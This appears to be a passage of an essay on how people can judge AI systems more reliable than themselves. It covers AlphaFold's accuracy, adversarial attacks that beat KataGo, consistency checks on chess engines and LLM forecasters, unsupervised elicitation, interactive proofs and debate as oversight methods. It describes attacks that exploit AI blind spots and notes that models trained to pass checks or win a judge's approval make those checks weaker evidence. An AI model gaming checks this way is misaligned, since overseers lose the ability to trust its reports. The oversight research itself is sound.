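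The published structures in that comparison are interpretations of experimental data, so some of the differences could be mistakes in those structures. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also checked 102 predictions against maps of the electrons in the crystals, which they had calculated without using the published structures. Among side chains (the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another) where AlphaFold's confidence was at least 70, about 20% differed substantially from the published structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. For pairs of crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. Of 733 amino acids that the original publications had singled out for discussion, the predictions for 53 (also 7%) contradicted the map.

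Users also have to know that the score measures local accuracy, so two parts of a protein can both score highly even if AlphaFold is wrong about how they fit together. In the predictions that Terwilliger and colleagues checked, distances between neighbouring atoms were typically off by 0.1 Å, while distances of around 50 Å were off by 0.7 Å. The predictions also left out molecules that bind to the protein and can change its shape. These errors matter to a chemist designing a drug to fit a particular pocket, but much less to a biologist comparing the overall shapes of distantly related proteins.

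Even imperfect predictions can be very useful when experiments follow. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes a test on 215 protein structures for which a standard method of interpreting X-ray data had probably failed. The method needs a similar structure as a starting point, and when AlphaFold's predictions filled that role, it worked for 208 of the 215.

AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predictions. Most are untested, and the tested proteins are not a random sample. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* notes that proteins that behave well in the laboratory also tend to be the ones AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. The study identified 551 human proteins for which AlphaFold had produced a long, realistic-looking segment but reported low confidence. Only 35 had an experimental structure covering much of the low-confidence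 region. Some of these predictions turned out to be mostly correct, so low confidence can be misleading too. The error rates in the table may differ for proteins that are hard to study.

### Cases chosen to be hard

A system that is right nearly all the time can still fail when someone chooses cases to make it fail. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go engine. Amateurs could defeat this program, but it won most of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help during the games.

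Retraining has not solved the problem. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: this one, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a network with a different design. Some worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

KataGo's record is consistent with all of this. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dangerous ring would come up by chance in one game out of 1,000, and that KataGo wins 10% of those games and 99.9% of the rest. It would win 99.8% of its games overall. If an opponent could bring about the ring in half of all games, KataGo's success rate would drop to 55%, even though the program had not changed. An average success rate depends on how the cases are chosen as well as on the system. If *s* is the share of hard cases, *h* the success rate on those and *e* the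 success rate on the rest, the average is *sh* + (1 − *s*)*e*. When *s* is tiny, *h* has almost no effect on the average, so a high average gives almost no information about *h*.

People who compose chess puzzles also choose hard cases. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which White can force checkmate by first checking on f6 and later sacrificing a bishop. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the mate. It spent 92.5% of its search on a capture and only 7.4% on the right first move, because the sacrifice looks bad until the whole mating sequence is visible. *Impartial Games* (2022) used chess positions built to imitate Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. In one, Leela's network preferred a rook check to the winning pawn move. Such positions differ from those in ordinary games, so Leela's results on one kind reveal little about how often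 it fails on the other.

A system can fail on unusual cases even when nobody designed them to make it fail. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, which has so few positions that the researchers could check them all. AlphaZero evaluated positions poorly when they were rare or absent in training. In some of these, the network picked the winning move but predicted a loss.

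A search can also pick out errors by itself. Suppose 20 moves are equally good, and an engine's score for each is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3 pawns. The scores are right on average, but the engine recommends the move with the highest score, which will be about 0.56 pawns too high on average. A test on randomly selected moves would miss this bias.

Users also select cases, often because they find them difficult. Suppose that a program reads 99% of easy scans correctly and 70% of difficult ones. If one scan in ten is difficult, it is right 96% of the time. A doctor who uses it only for difficult scans should expect it to be right 70% of the time. Accepting its readings may still be her better option if she would be right only 60% of the time on her own. The first premise of the argument then remains true for these cases, but she would be wrong to tell a patient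 that the program is 96% reliable.

Ring-shaped groups occur in legal positions on an ordinary board, and before the attack nobody had a reason to exclude them from KataGo's domain, as one might now do to protect the argument. If "the domain" just means the cases the system gets right, users can't tell whether their case belongs to it without already knowing the answer. A useful definition has to refer to something they can check beforehand, such as how closely a case resembles those in the tests. Even then, they may not know which similarities affect the system's accuracy.

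### What the user's own reasons add

Some philosophers hold that when a system is more reliable than its user and the case is an ordinary one, the user should stop weighing the evidence personally. Linda Zagzebski defends this view, called preemptionism, for human authorities. On this view, if someone is better than you at finding the truth, their verdict should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. The usual defence, an argument from track records that goes back to Joseph Raz, is that you will be right less often if you sometimes override a more reliable authority than if you always follow it.

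The argument is strong where it applies. Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. A user overrides 60 of its answers, 15 of which were wrong. The user corrects 15 mistakes but introduces 45, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92%. Overriding improves accuracy only if the system is wrong on more than half of the answers the user overrides, and it is wrong on only 5% overall.

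But a user who never overrides the system can still learn something from disagreeing with it. Suppose that the system is right 95% of the time, the user is right 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. Over 1,000 cases, when they agree, the system is right in 665 out of 680, or 98%. When they disagree, it is right in 285 out of 320, or 89%. The system's answer is more likely to be right either way, so the user should accept it, but the user has more reason to order another test before an irreversible operation when they disagree. The user's own reasons change how likely the system's answer is to be right, so the premise that they add nothing is false in this example.

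Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that preemptionism, the view that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons, is especially risky when the authority is an AI system. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered whatever they know. A human expert who is wrong may hesitate or argue incoherently, but AI systems often fail without such warning signs. A doctor who gives up her own reasons in favor of an unexplained diagnosis also gets no new reasons to replace them.

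Lange proposes a total-evidence view, on which the system's verdict counts as a weighty reason alongside the user's own. Users should normally defer, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
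- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

A preemptionist could accept much of this list, because validation, recurring errors and disagreement among authorities all bear on whether the system is the better judge of the case, which preemptionists assume. The dispute is over whether the user's own evidence should still count. A biochemist may know that a protein holds a metal ion that AlphaFold omits from its prediction. It would be strange to ignore this just because AlphaFold is usually better at predicting shapes. In chess, the system is given the whole position, so users rarely have information that it lacks, though they may understand something it misses, such as a fortress.

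People may find exceptions too readily. Lange's rule requires users to reconsider, which may only mean looking again, and this has fewer drawbacks than overriding the system. But how well the rule works depends on whether users can tell relevant evidence from a strong feeling, and arguments about the nature of authority can't settle that. Hospitals and laboratories could measure how well users do this by recording cases in which people disagreed with a system and the correct answer later became known.

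Lange also points out that people who always defer may lose the skills they need to notice exceptions. He thinks few current systems meet the conditions for deference, and that the closest are narrow programs for reading medical images that have gone through rigorous clinical trials and let doctors question unusual results.

### Choosing an expert without being one

Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments and replies to each other, the opinions of other experts, assessments of the two experts' expertise (such as credentials), signs of bias or self-interest, and track records.

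Several of these become less useful when the expert is an AI system. Training on human approval can make wrong arguments more persuasive, and agreement between models that make the same mistakes adds little evidence. Credentials and self-interest still matter, but they mainly concern the people who test or sell the system. Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best guide, because some predictions become easy to check. A novice who can't calculate an eclipse can look at the sky on the predicted day. A beginner who can't evaluate Qc1 can see who wins the game, though the result doesn't settle whether the move was good.

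Ferrario and colleagues argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can't be experts, however accurate they are, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities they don't have. They suggest that a person who uses a system well can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert and an authority. On their account, accuracy alone doesn't oblige people to accept a system's predictions.

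Lange prefers a broader definition of authority, which requires only being in a better position to provide reliable information. The choice between these definitions makes only a limited difference to reliance, since a parent can be justified in believing a thermometer's reading even though the thermometer has no understanding of fever. Whether a person and the system together do better than the system alone is also an empirical question, because the person can improve the result by catching the system's rare blunders or worsen it by overruling the system too often.

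### Reliance and trust

Accuracy may also be insufficient because science depends on people who can answer for their work. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, notes that scientists constantly use results they can't check, as when a biologist has to accept a statistician's analysis. Many philosophers hold that this requires trust in a moral sense, because the statistician could betray the biologist by being careless or dishonest. A machine that fails hasn't betrayed anyone, so people can rely on it but can't trust it in this sense.

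A scientist who doesn't understand a microscope can trust the people who designed it and do understand it. Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI systems don't allow this kind of trust, since nobody understands all the relevant workings and can take informed responsibility for them. In one of her examples of what can go wrong, researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whenever it appeared in a picture, almost regardless of what else was there. Even they didn't entirely understand why it worked. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but objects that they explain only reliance and leave out responsibility.

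Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold. He argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without anyone understanding everything it has learned, provided that experiments have convincingly shown it to be reliable in the relevant context and the scientists can trust the researchers who tested it. The study by Terwilliger and colleagues fits this description. Its readers have to trust that the team compared the structures honestly and carefully, and the team can take responsibility for that.

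Ortmann's answer seems right for cases that resemble the tests, but Koskinen's worry is more serious for cases that don't. An engineer who understands a bridge can often predict how it will bear an untried load. A tester who has only watched an opaque system succeed can vouch for it under the tested conditions, but can say much less about new ones. Trustworthy testers of KataGo could have reported its record accurately without warning anyone about the ring.

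Scientists face this problem when they can't observe the truth directly. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) study the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes. Its data are so sparse that many different images fit them, and no one can check directly which is right. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can still establish that an opaque machine-learning method is reliable, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks. They see little need to make the method itself explainable when those checks are in place.

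They worry more about the simulations some proposed methods depend on. Astronomers use simulations of hot gas around black holes to interpret observations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, but don't fully understand why the simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A network trained on them could reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about the black hole.

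## Finding errors through inconsistency

Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win the cup without getting through the group stage, so the first probability can't be higher than the second. At least one forecast must be wrong. A person can see this without knowing anything about Argentina's players, but can't tell from the contradiction alone which forecast is wrong.

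Fluri and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general test. Let P be a relation between questions, and let Q be a relation that must then hold between their true answers. In the World Cup example, P says that the first event can happen only if the second does, and Q says that the first probability is no higher than the second. If *f*(*x*) is the system's answer to question *x*, the system is consistent when

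P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) implies Q(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

True answers always satisfy Q, so answers that violate it can't all be true. The tester has to understand how the questions are related but doesn't need to know any of the answers. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that they use it when a program's individual outputs are hard to check. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 100° may still know that it equals the sine of 80°.

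The size of a violation also sets a minimum for the error. In the World Cup example, at least one forecast must be off by 5 percentage points or more. If both were off by less, the true chance of winning the cup would be above 45% and the true chance of surviving the group stage below 45%, which is impossible.

### Four checks on a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with four checks that any club player can follow:

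- If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- If the board has no pawns and nobody can castle, turning or reflecting it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- If the two sides swap pieces and places, the player to move should have the same chances as before.
- If a player makes the move that Leela recommends, the evaluation should stay about the same, because it already assumes good play.

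For the second check, they generated 200,000 random positions with four non-pawn pieces on each side. For each of the other checks, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela's evaluations ranged from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Check | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
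| Recommended move played | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small differences were common, but large ones were very rare. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale, in about 180 of the rotated or reflected positions and about 120 of the positions where it played its own recommended move. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points.

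The last of the four checks exposed the blunder Re8. Black's estimated chances fell from 68% to 0%, which by itself showed only that at least one estimate was badly wrong. The nearby checkmate showed that the 68% estimate was the wrong one.

Leela did far better when the sides were swapped than on the other checks, probably because its network always receives the board from the point of view of the player to move. A position and its swapped version are then nearly identical inputs, so the network will evaluate them alike even if the evaluation is poor. Passing a check because of the input format is not evidence that an engine plays well.

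More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues increased the search from 400 to 3,200 runs, failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. At that rate, each doubling of the search removes between a third and a half of the remaining failures.

They found more of the serious failures by looking for them deliberately. Their program started with 1,000 random positions, kept those where turning the board by 180° changed the evaluation most, and combined and altered them to produce new ones. With 1,600 runs of search per position, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.2–0.5% of the positions found this way, compared with 0.05% of random ones. Differences above 0.05 were less common, appearing in about 9% of the positions found this way and 15% of random ones. As with KataGo, a low average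 failure rate is weak evidence of how the system will perform on cases chosen to be hard.

Stockfish also failed all four checks. One version scored positions with an older hand-written rule instead of a neural network. When Fluri and colleagues gave it enough extra search to play as well as the neural version, it was more consistent on most measures, but with equal search it was no more consistent. *Beyond Accuracy* describes similar symmetry tests in which Stockfish looked much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. So the failure rates depend heavily on the search and the positions, and they don't rank engines by strength.

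### Bail decisions and early forecasters

The rule can also expose errors where people disagree about the right answer. Two people may disagree about how readily a court should grant bail but still agree that an additional crime shouldn't help a suspect get it. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered versions of each, changing the number of earlier crimes or the seriousness of the latest one. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a now very old OpenAI model, whether each suspect should get bail. For 78 suspects (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

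The other 95% may still have received bad decisions, because a program that refused bail to everyone would never contradict itself in this way. Fluri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo did fairly well because each record contained only a few facts, which makes a simple rule easy to apply.

A second legal test used a small language model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions to "violation".

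In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as forecasters and found them much less consistent. They asked the models about events and their opposites, reworded the same questions, and asked for quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in successive years. They also checked whether the models' probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A).

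| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo: strong violations | GPT-4: strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are hard to compare because the checks were scored differently. A violation counted as strong if its score was above 0.2. The score for Bayes' rule was the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 was enough, while the probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to less than 80% or more than 120% to count as a strong violation.

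Fluri and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A system can learn to pass one check without becoming more consistent in general.

### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Fluri and colleagues concluded that such contradictions made all of these models' forecasts untrustworthy. That is too strict if it covers small contradictions. A forecaster that gives an event a 48% chance on one occasion and 50% on another may still be useful. To tell serious contradictions from small ones, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how much money a trader could make from them.

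Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election and will buy or sell bets at those prices. A trader can sell it a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so makes at least 20 cents whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues used a slightly different kind of market, in which prices move as the trader bets. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the profit a trader can guarantee is

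−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

With probabilities of 50% and 60%, the profit is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues took as the threshold for a violation. With 89% and 1%, the total is also 10 points away from 100%, but the profit is nearly six times as large. That seems right, because the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance matters more to most decisions than the difference between 50% and 60%.

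Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters built on models current in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. On questions from prediction markets, o1-mini exceeded the threshold for 58% of the pairs of an event and its opposite. Because the outcomes were known, they could compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

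On the market questions, the correlation between average guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.62, so the less consistent forecasters were usually less accurate. On questions generated from news articles, it was 0.49. The most informative check compared the chance of two events both happening with the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check that compared the chances of an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that did better on this check tended to be less accurate.

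Some consistency checks reveal little, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question can pass them. Its forecasts are useless, but its probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to 1, and its answers don't change when questions are reworded. It fails the conditional check, which requires P(A and B) to equal P(A) × P(B given A), because it answers 0.5 for P(A and B) when the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

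These correlations are across forecasters, so they can help someone choose between two systems before the events happen, but they don't show that a particular forecast is right. Paleka and colleagues prepared 3,000 checks for such comparisons, on questions about events up to 2028. The correlations may also exist only because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's probabilities to make them consistent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

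### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

Newer forecasters still contradict themselves. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it about groups of related events. When it forecast an event and its opposite in separate queries, the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the average squared difference). *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most language models understood how outcomes that exclude or include one another are related. These findings are compatible, since a model may understand a rule and still break it when it answers questions separately. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) reports that when several models are combined, the probabilities they give for the different outcomes of one event often don't add up to 100%.

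Yuan and colleagues use a small example to show why contradictions are hard to repair. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, worse for anyone who needed only that one. The pair still improves as a whole. The errors change from 0 and 20 points to 5 and 15, so the sum of their squares falls from 400 to 250. That sum always falls when someone moves inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent ones, because the true probabilities are consistent.

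The reasons behind the forecasts may show which probability to change, which the contradiction alone can't. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller language model to read all the questions in a group, along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning, and produce new probabilities.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model with GPT-5.1's reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% |
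| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% |

The trained model removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent probabilities removed all of it but improved accuracy much less, and the untrained model also removed all of it but made the forecasts worse. Consistency alone doesn't explain the 9.3% improvement, because the training rewarded accuracy on earlier questions with known outcomes. For questions whose outcomes will never be known, developers would have to train on different questions and hope that the skill carries over.

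### Taking the most coherent answers as true

Several researchers have used consistency to find right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for a model's knowledge in its activations. They wrote every question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and ran both versions through the model. They then trained a probe that turned the activations into two probabilities of truth, *p*⁺ for the first version and *p*⁻ for the second. Without using any correct answers, they looked for the probe that minimized

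(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 50% would also meet that condition, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 50%. The method beat simply asking the model, but not methods trained on correct answers. A probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true gets the same score as a perfect probe, however much unlabelled data is used. Someone therefore has to decide which of the probe's outputs means "true".

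Many things besides truth reverse when an answer changes from "Yes" to "No". If the text mentions a character's opinion, the character agrees with one version and disagrees with the other, so a probe that tracks that opinion passes the test just as well as one that tracks the truth. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method can pick up such opinions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to an unstated assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" has been removed.

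Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement, that each answer should be easy to predict from the others. Their method labels many claims at once as true or false and gives the whole set a score:

α × Σ log P(label of claim *i*, given claim *i* and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the model labels four solutions to arithmetic problems. If it would predict each label with 90% probability from the other three, the logarithms of the four probabilities sum to −0.4. If it recognizes no pattern in the labels and would give each only 30%, the sum is −4.8. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second part of the score subtracts points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem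 as true.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that best fits the others and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the finished labels and tested it on new claims.

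| Task | Trained on its own coherent labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to arithmetic problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The blog task is the most relevant to systems that are better than their judges. Five people who attempted it were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been poor training data. The model's own labels worked nearly as well as the correct ones. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet using coherent labels instead of human ones. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. Another model gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the results in the table.

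The method finds only concepts that the model already has. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the other labels could not lead it to such an arbitrary preference.

A search for consistent labels might also find a concept other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the Burns method, and a method similar to Wen's that needs less compute, on harder data. In one test, they added a character who agreed with one of two arithmetic solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another, they asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than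 their factual correctness.

They also mixed arithmetic solutions with claims about political values. All the methods that did not use correct labels for the task labeled the political claims about as confidently as the arithmetic. A user without ground truth would have seen only a confident, orderly set of labels in each of these tests.

### Consistent and wrong

A system can pass every consistency check and still be wrong about everything. An engine that had solved chess perfectly but with the aim reversed, so that it counted being checkmated as a win, would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks in every position, which Leela doesn't. Turning a board without pawns wouldn't change its evaluation, and neither would swapping the sides, playing the only legal move or playing the move it recommends. The checks can't detect the problem because none of them depends on who wins, but a single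 finished game would reveal it.

Less extreme errors can be just as consistent. A forecaster that overrates Argentina might give it a 50% chance of winning the cup, 65% of reaching the final and 95% of surviving the group stage, and adjust the other teams' chances to match. If the right figures are 15%, 25% and 85%, all three forecasts are wrong, but they will pass every consistency check.

Real models make repeated errors of this kind. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied cases where a language model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked the same question. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but their repeated errors were just as common or more common. All four types of error detection it tested struggled to detect the repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's activations helped, because the repeated errors often differed between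 models.

Passing a consistency check makes answers more likely to be right if wrong answers would often fail it. Suppose a system gives 1,000 pairs of related answers, and the 900 pairs in which both answers are right always pass. If the check catches 60 of the 100 pairs that contain an error, 900 of the remaining 940 are right, or about 96%. If it catches only 5, the share is 900 of 995, or about 90.5%, barely more than the 90% before the check.

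The value of *d* depends on how the system reaches its answers. If it works out two related forecasts from different evidence, a mistake in one is unlikely to come with a matching mistake in the other, so *d* is high. If both forecasts rest on the same false belief about Argentina's strength, they will agree despite the error, so *d* is low. Training a system to pass the checks also makes passing them weaker evidence, just as training it to win a judge's approval makes that approval weaker evidence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) surveys several methods of training language models to give more coherent probabilities, and the consistency of models trained this way is weaker evidence than it was before the training.

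*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of when coherent answers are likely to be right. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability a model assigns to the whole set. In the paper's example, a model assigns a 30% probability to a person using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and at most 17.5% to any other combination. The most coherent answer is therefore mayonnaise for both, although mustard is more popular for burgers alone.

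Whether it is also the best guess depends on whether the model is right about which sauces go together. Qiu and colleagues prove that preferring coherent answers gives the best guaranteed accuracy among methods of a certain kind when the model's expectations are as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers. The guarantee also requires some correct labels. Language models learn their expectations from human writing, which may explain why Wen and colleagues' method worked so well on arithmetic and common misconceptions. There is less reason to expect the most coherent answers to be true on questions that people have mostly got wrong or never considered.

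Coherence among related answers is much stronger evidence when somebody can check one of them, as with the checkmate after Re8. AlphaZero's evaluations could agree throughout its line for Qc1, but nobody can independently score any position in that line.

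## Questioning an argument one could not have produced

People can sometimes find the fault in an argument they could never have written. A passenger who couldn't plan a railway timetable can still notice that a train is listed as leaving a station before it arrives. Similarly, someone who can't score the positions in AlphaZero's line for Qc1 can ask what happens if Black pushes a pawn instead of following the line. It is harder to say how much to trust an argument when such questions reveal no fault.

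For some claims, computer scientists have a precise method of questioning called an interactive proof. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier requests parts of the evidence, checks them and decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier chooses the parts, often at random, so the prover can't prepare only the ones that will pass. A good procedure accepts most true claims and rejects most false ones, even if the prover lies as cleverly as possible.

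### Random checks of a schedule

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this idea to a person reviewing a language model's work. In its example, the model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet for this to be true: each speaker and room must be available, and none can have two sessions at once. The organizer then picks one requirement at random, asks the model to point to the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the requirement that Lee not have two sessions at once fails, whatever explanation the model gives.

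Suppose the list has ten requirements and the schedule violates one. Checking one requirement at random misses the fault 90% of the time. The chance that 44 independent checks all miss it is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%, so an organizer who insists on 44 passed checks will rarely accept a faulty schedule.

But people make mistakes when they check. If the organizer gets 1% of the comparisons wrong, and each mistake makes a satisfied requirement look violated, a faultless schedule passes all 44 checks only 64% of the time (0.99⁴⁴). Each extra check makes the organizer more likely to reject a claim, whether it is false or true. Mistakes can also hide a real conflict, so the organizer needs 45 checks instead of 44.

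Zhang and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop. The organizer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/*q*, where *q* is the highest chance that a check, as this person performs it, passes a false claim. A failed check ends the review. An organizer who wants at most a 1% chance of accepting a false claim accepts when the score reaches 100. In the example, *q* is 1 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.901, so each pass multiplies the score by about 1.11, and it goes above 100 at the 45th. They prove two guarantees:

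- If the claim is false, the chance that the organizer ever accepts it is at most the chosen level, however the model adapts its answers.
- If the claim is true and the organizer has time for enough checks, the chance of acceptance is at least *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × …, where *a* is the chance that the model answers a question adequately and *c* is the chance that the person checks the answer correctly.

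The claim must be definitely true or false, and each check must have a known chance of exposing a fault if there is one. In the schedule, that chance comes from drawing at random from a complete list that the organizer wrote before the conversation began. Nobody could calculate the chance if the organizer asked whatever came to mind. The limit on the person's mistakes must also hold when the model gives accurate records in a confusing form. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether real reviewers can meet such a limit.

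### When one fault is enough

Random checks are a poor way to review this schedule. Checking each of the ten requirements once takes ten comparisons instead of 45, and a sound schedule then passes 90% of the time. Random checks don't suit longer lists either. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements, a person who checks correctly 90% of the time would need 332 random checks to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, and a sound schedule would almost never pass them all.

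Random checks save work when any fault, however small, shows up in a large share of the possible checks. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds described a test like this for multiplying square matrices, or tables of numbers. To check that A times B equals C, the verifier picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones and compares A(B*t*) with C*t*. If a single entry of C is wrong, the two results differ whenever *t* has a one in the matching place, which happens half the time. With more wrong entries, the chance that they differ is still at least half. The chance that seven such tests all miss a wrong product is therefore less than 1%. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, seven tests take about 42 million additions and multiplications, compared with two billion for multiplying A by B directly.

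The figures below assume that the person makes a mistake on 1% of checks and that every mistake leads to the wrong decision.

| Claim and method | Checks | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, random requirements | 45 | at most 0.9% | at least 64% |
| Schedule, each requirement once | 10 | at most 1% | at least 90% |
| Matrix product, Freivalds' test | 7 | at most 0.8% | at least 93% |

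In all three cases, the person could run the checks on a finished answer without a conversation. A conversation is more useful when the full argument is too large to write down.

### Settling a dispute by playing it out

Most claims about chess moves need arguments of that size. Proving that Leela's move Re8 is safe for Black would mean finding an answer to every White reply, then to every reply to each of those answers, and so on. A single White reply that works against every defence would refute the claim.

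Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses this difference. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which has won. In the chess example, the proposer says that Re8 is safe, and the opponent names the White move that supposedly refutes it. The proposer gives Black's answer, the opponent gives White's next move, and they continue until they reach a position the judge can assess. After Re8, the judge follows one line out of billions to a checkmate, which a beginner can recognize.

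If both debaters play perfectly, the one who is right wins, because the opponent can always steer the line of play to a position that exposes a bad move, and the proposer can answer every attempt to discredit a good one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form, in which two debaters take turns arguing and the judge looks at the whole exchange. In theory, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the solution would take astronomically long to compute.

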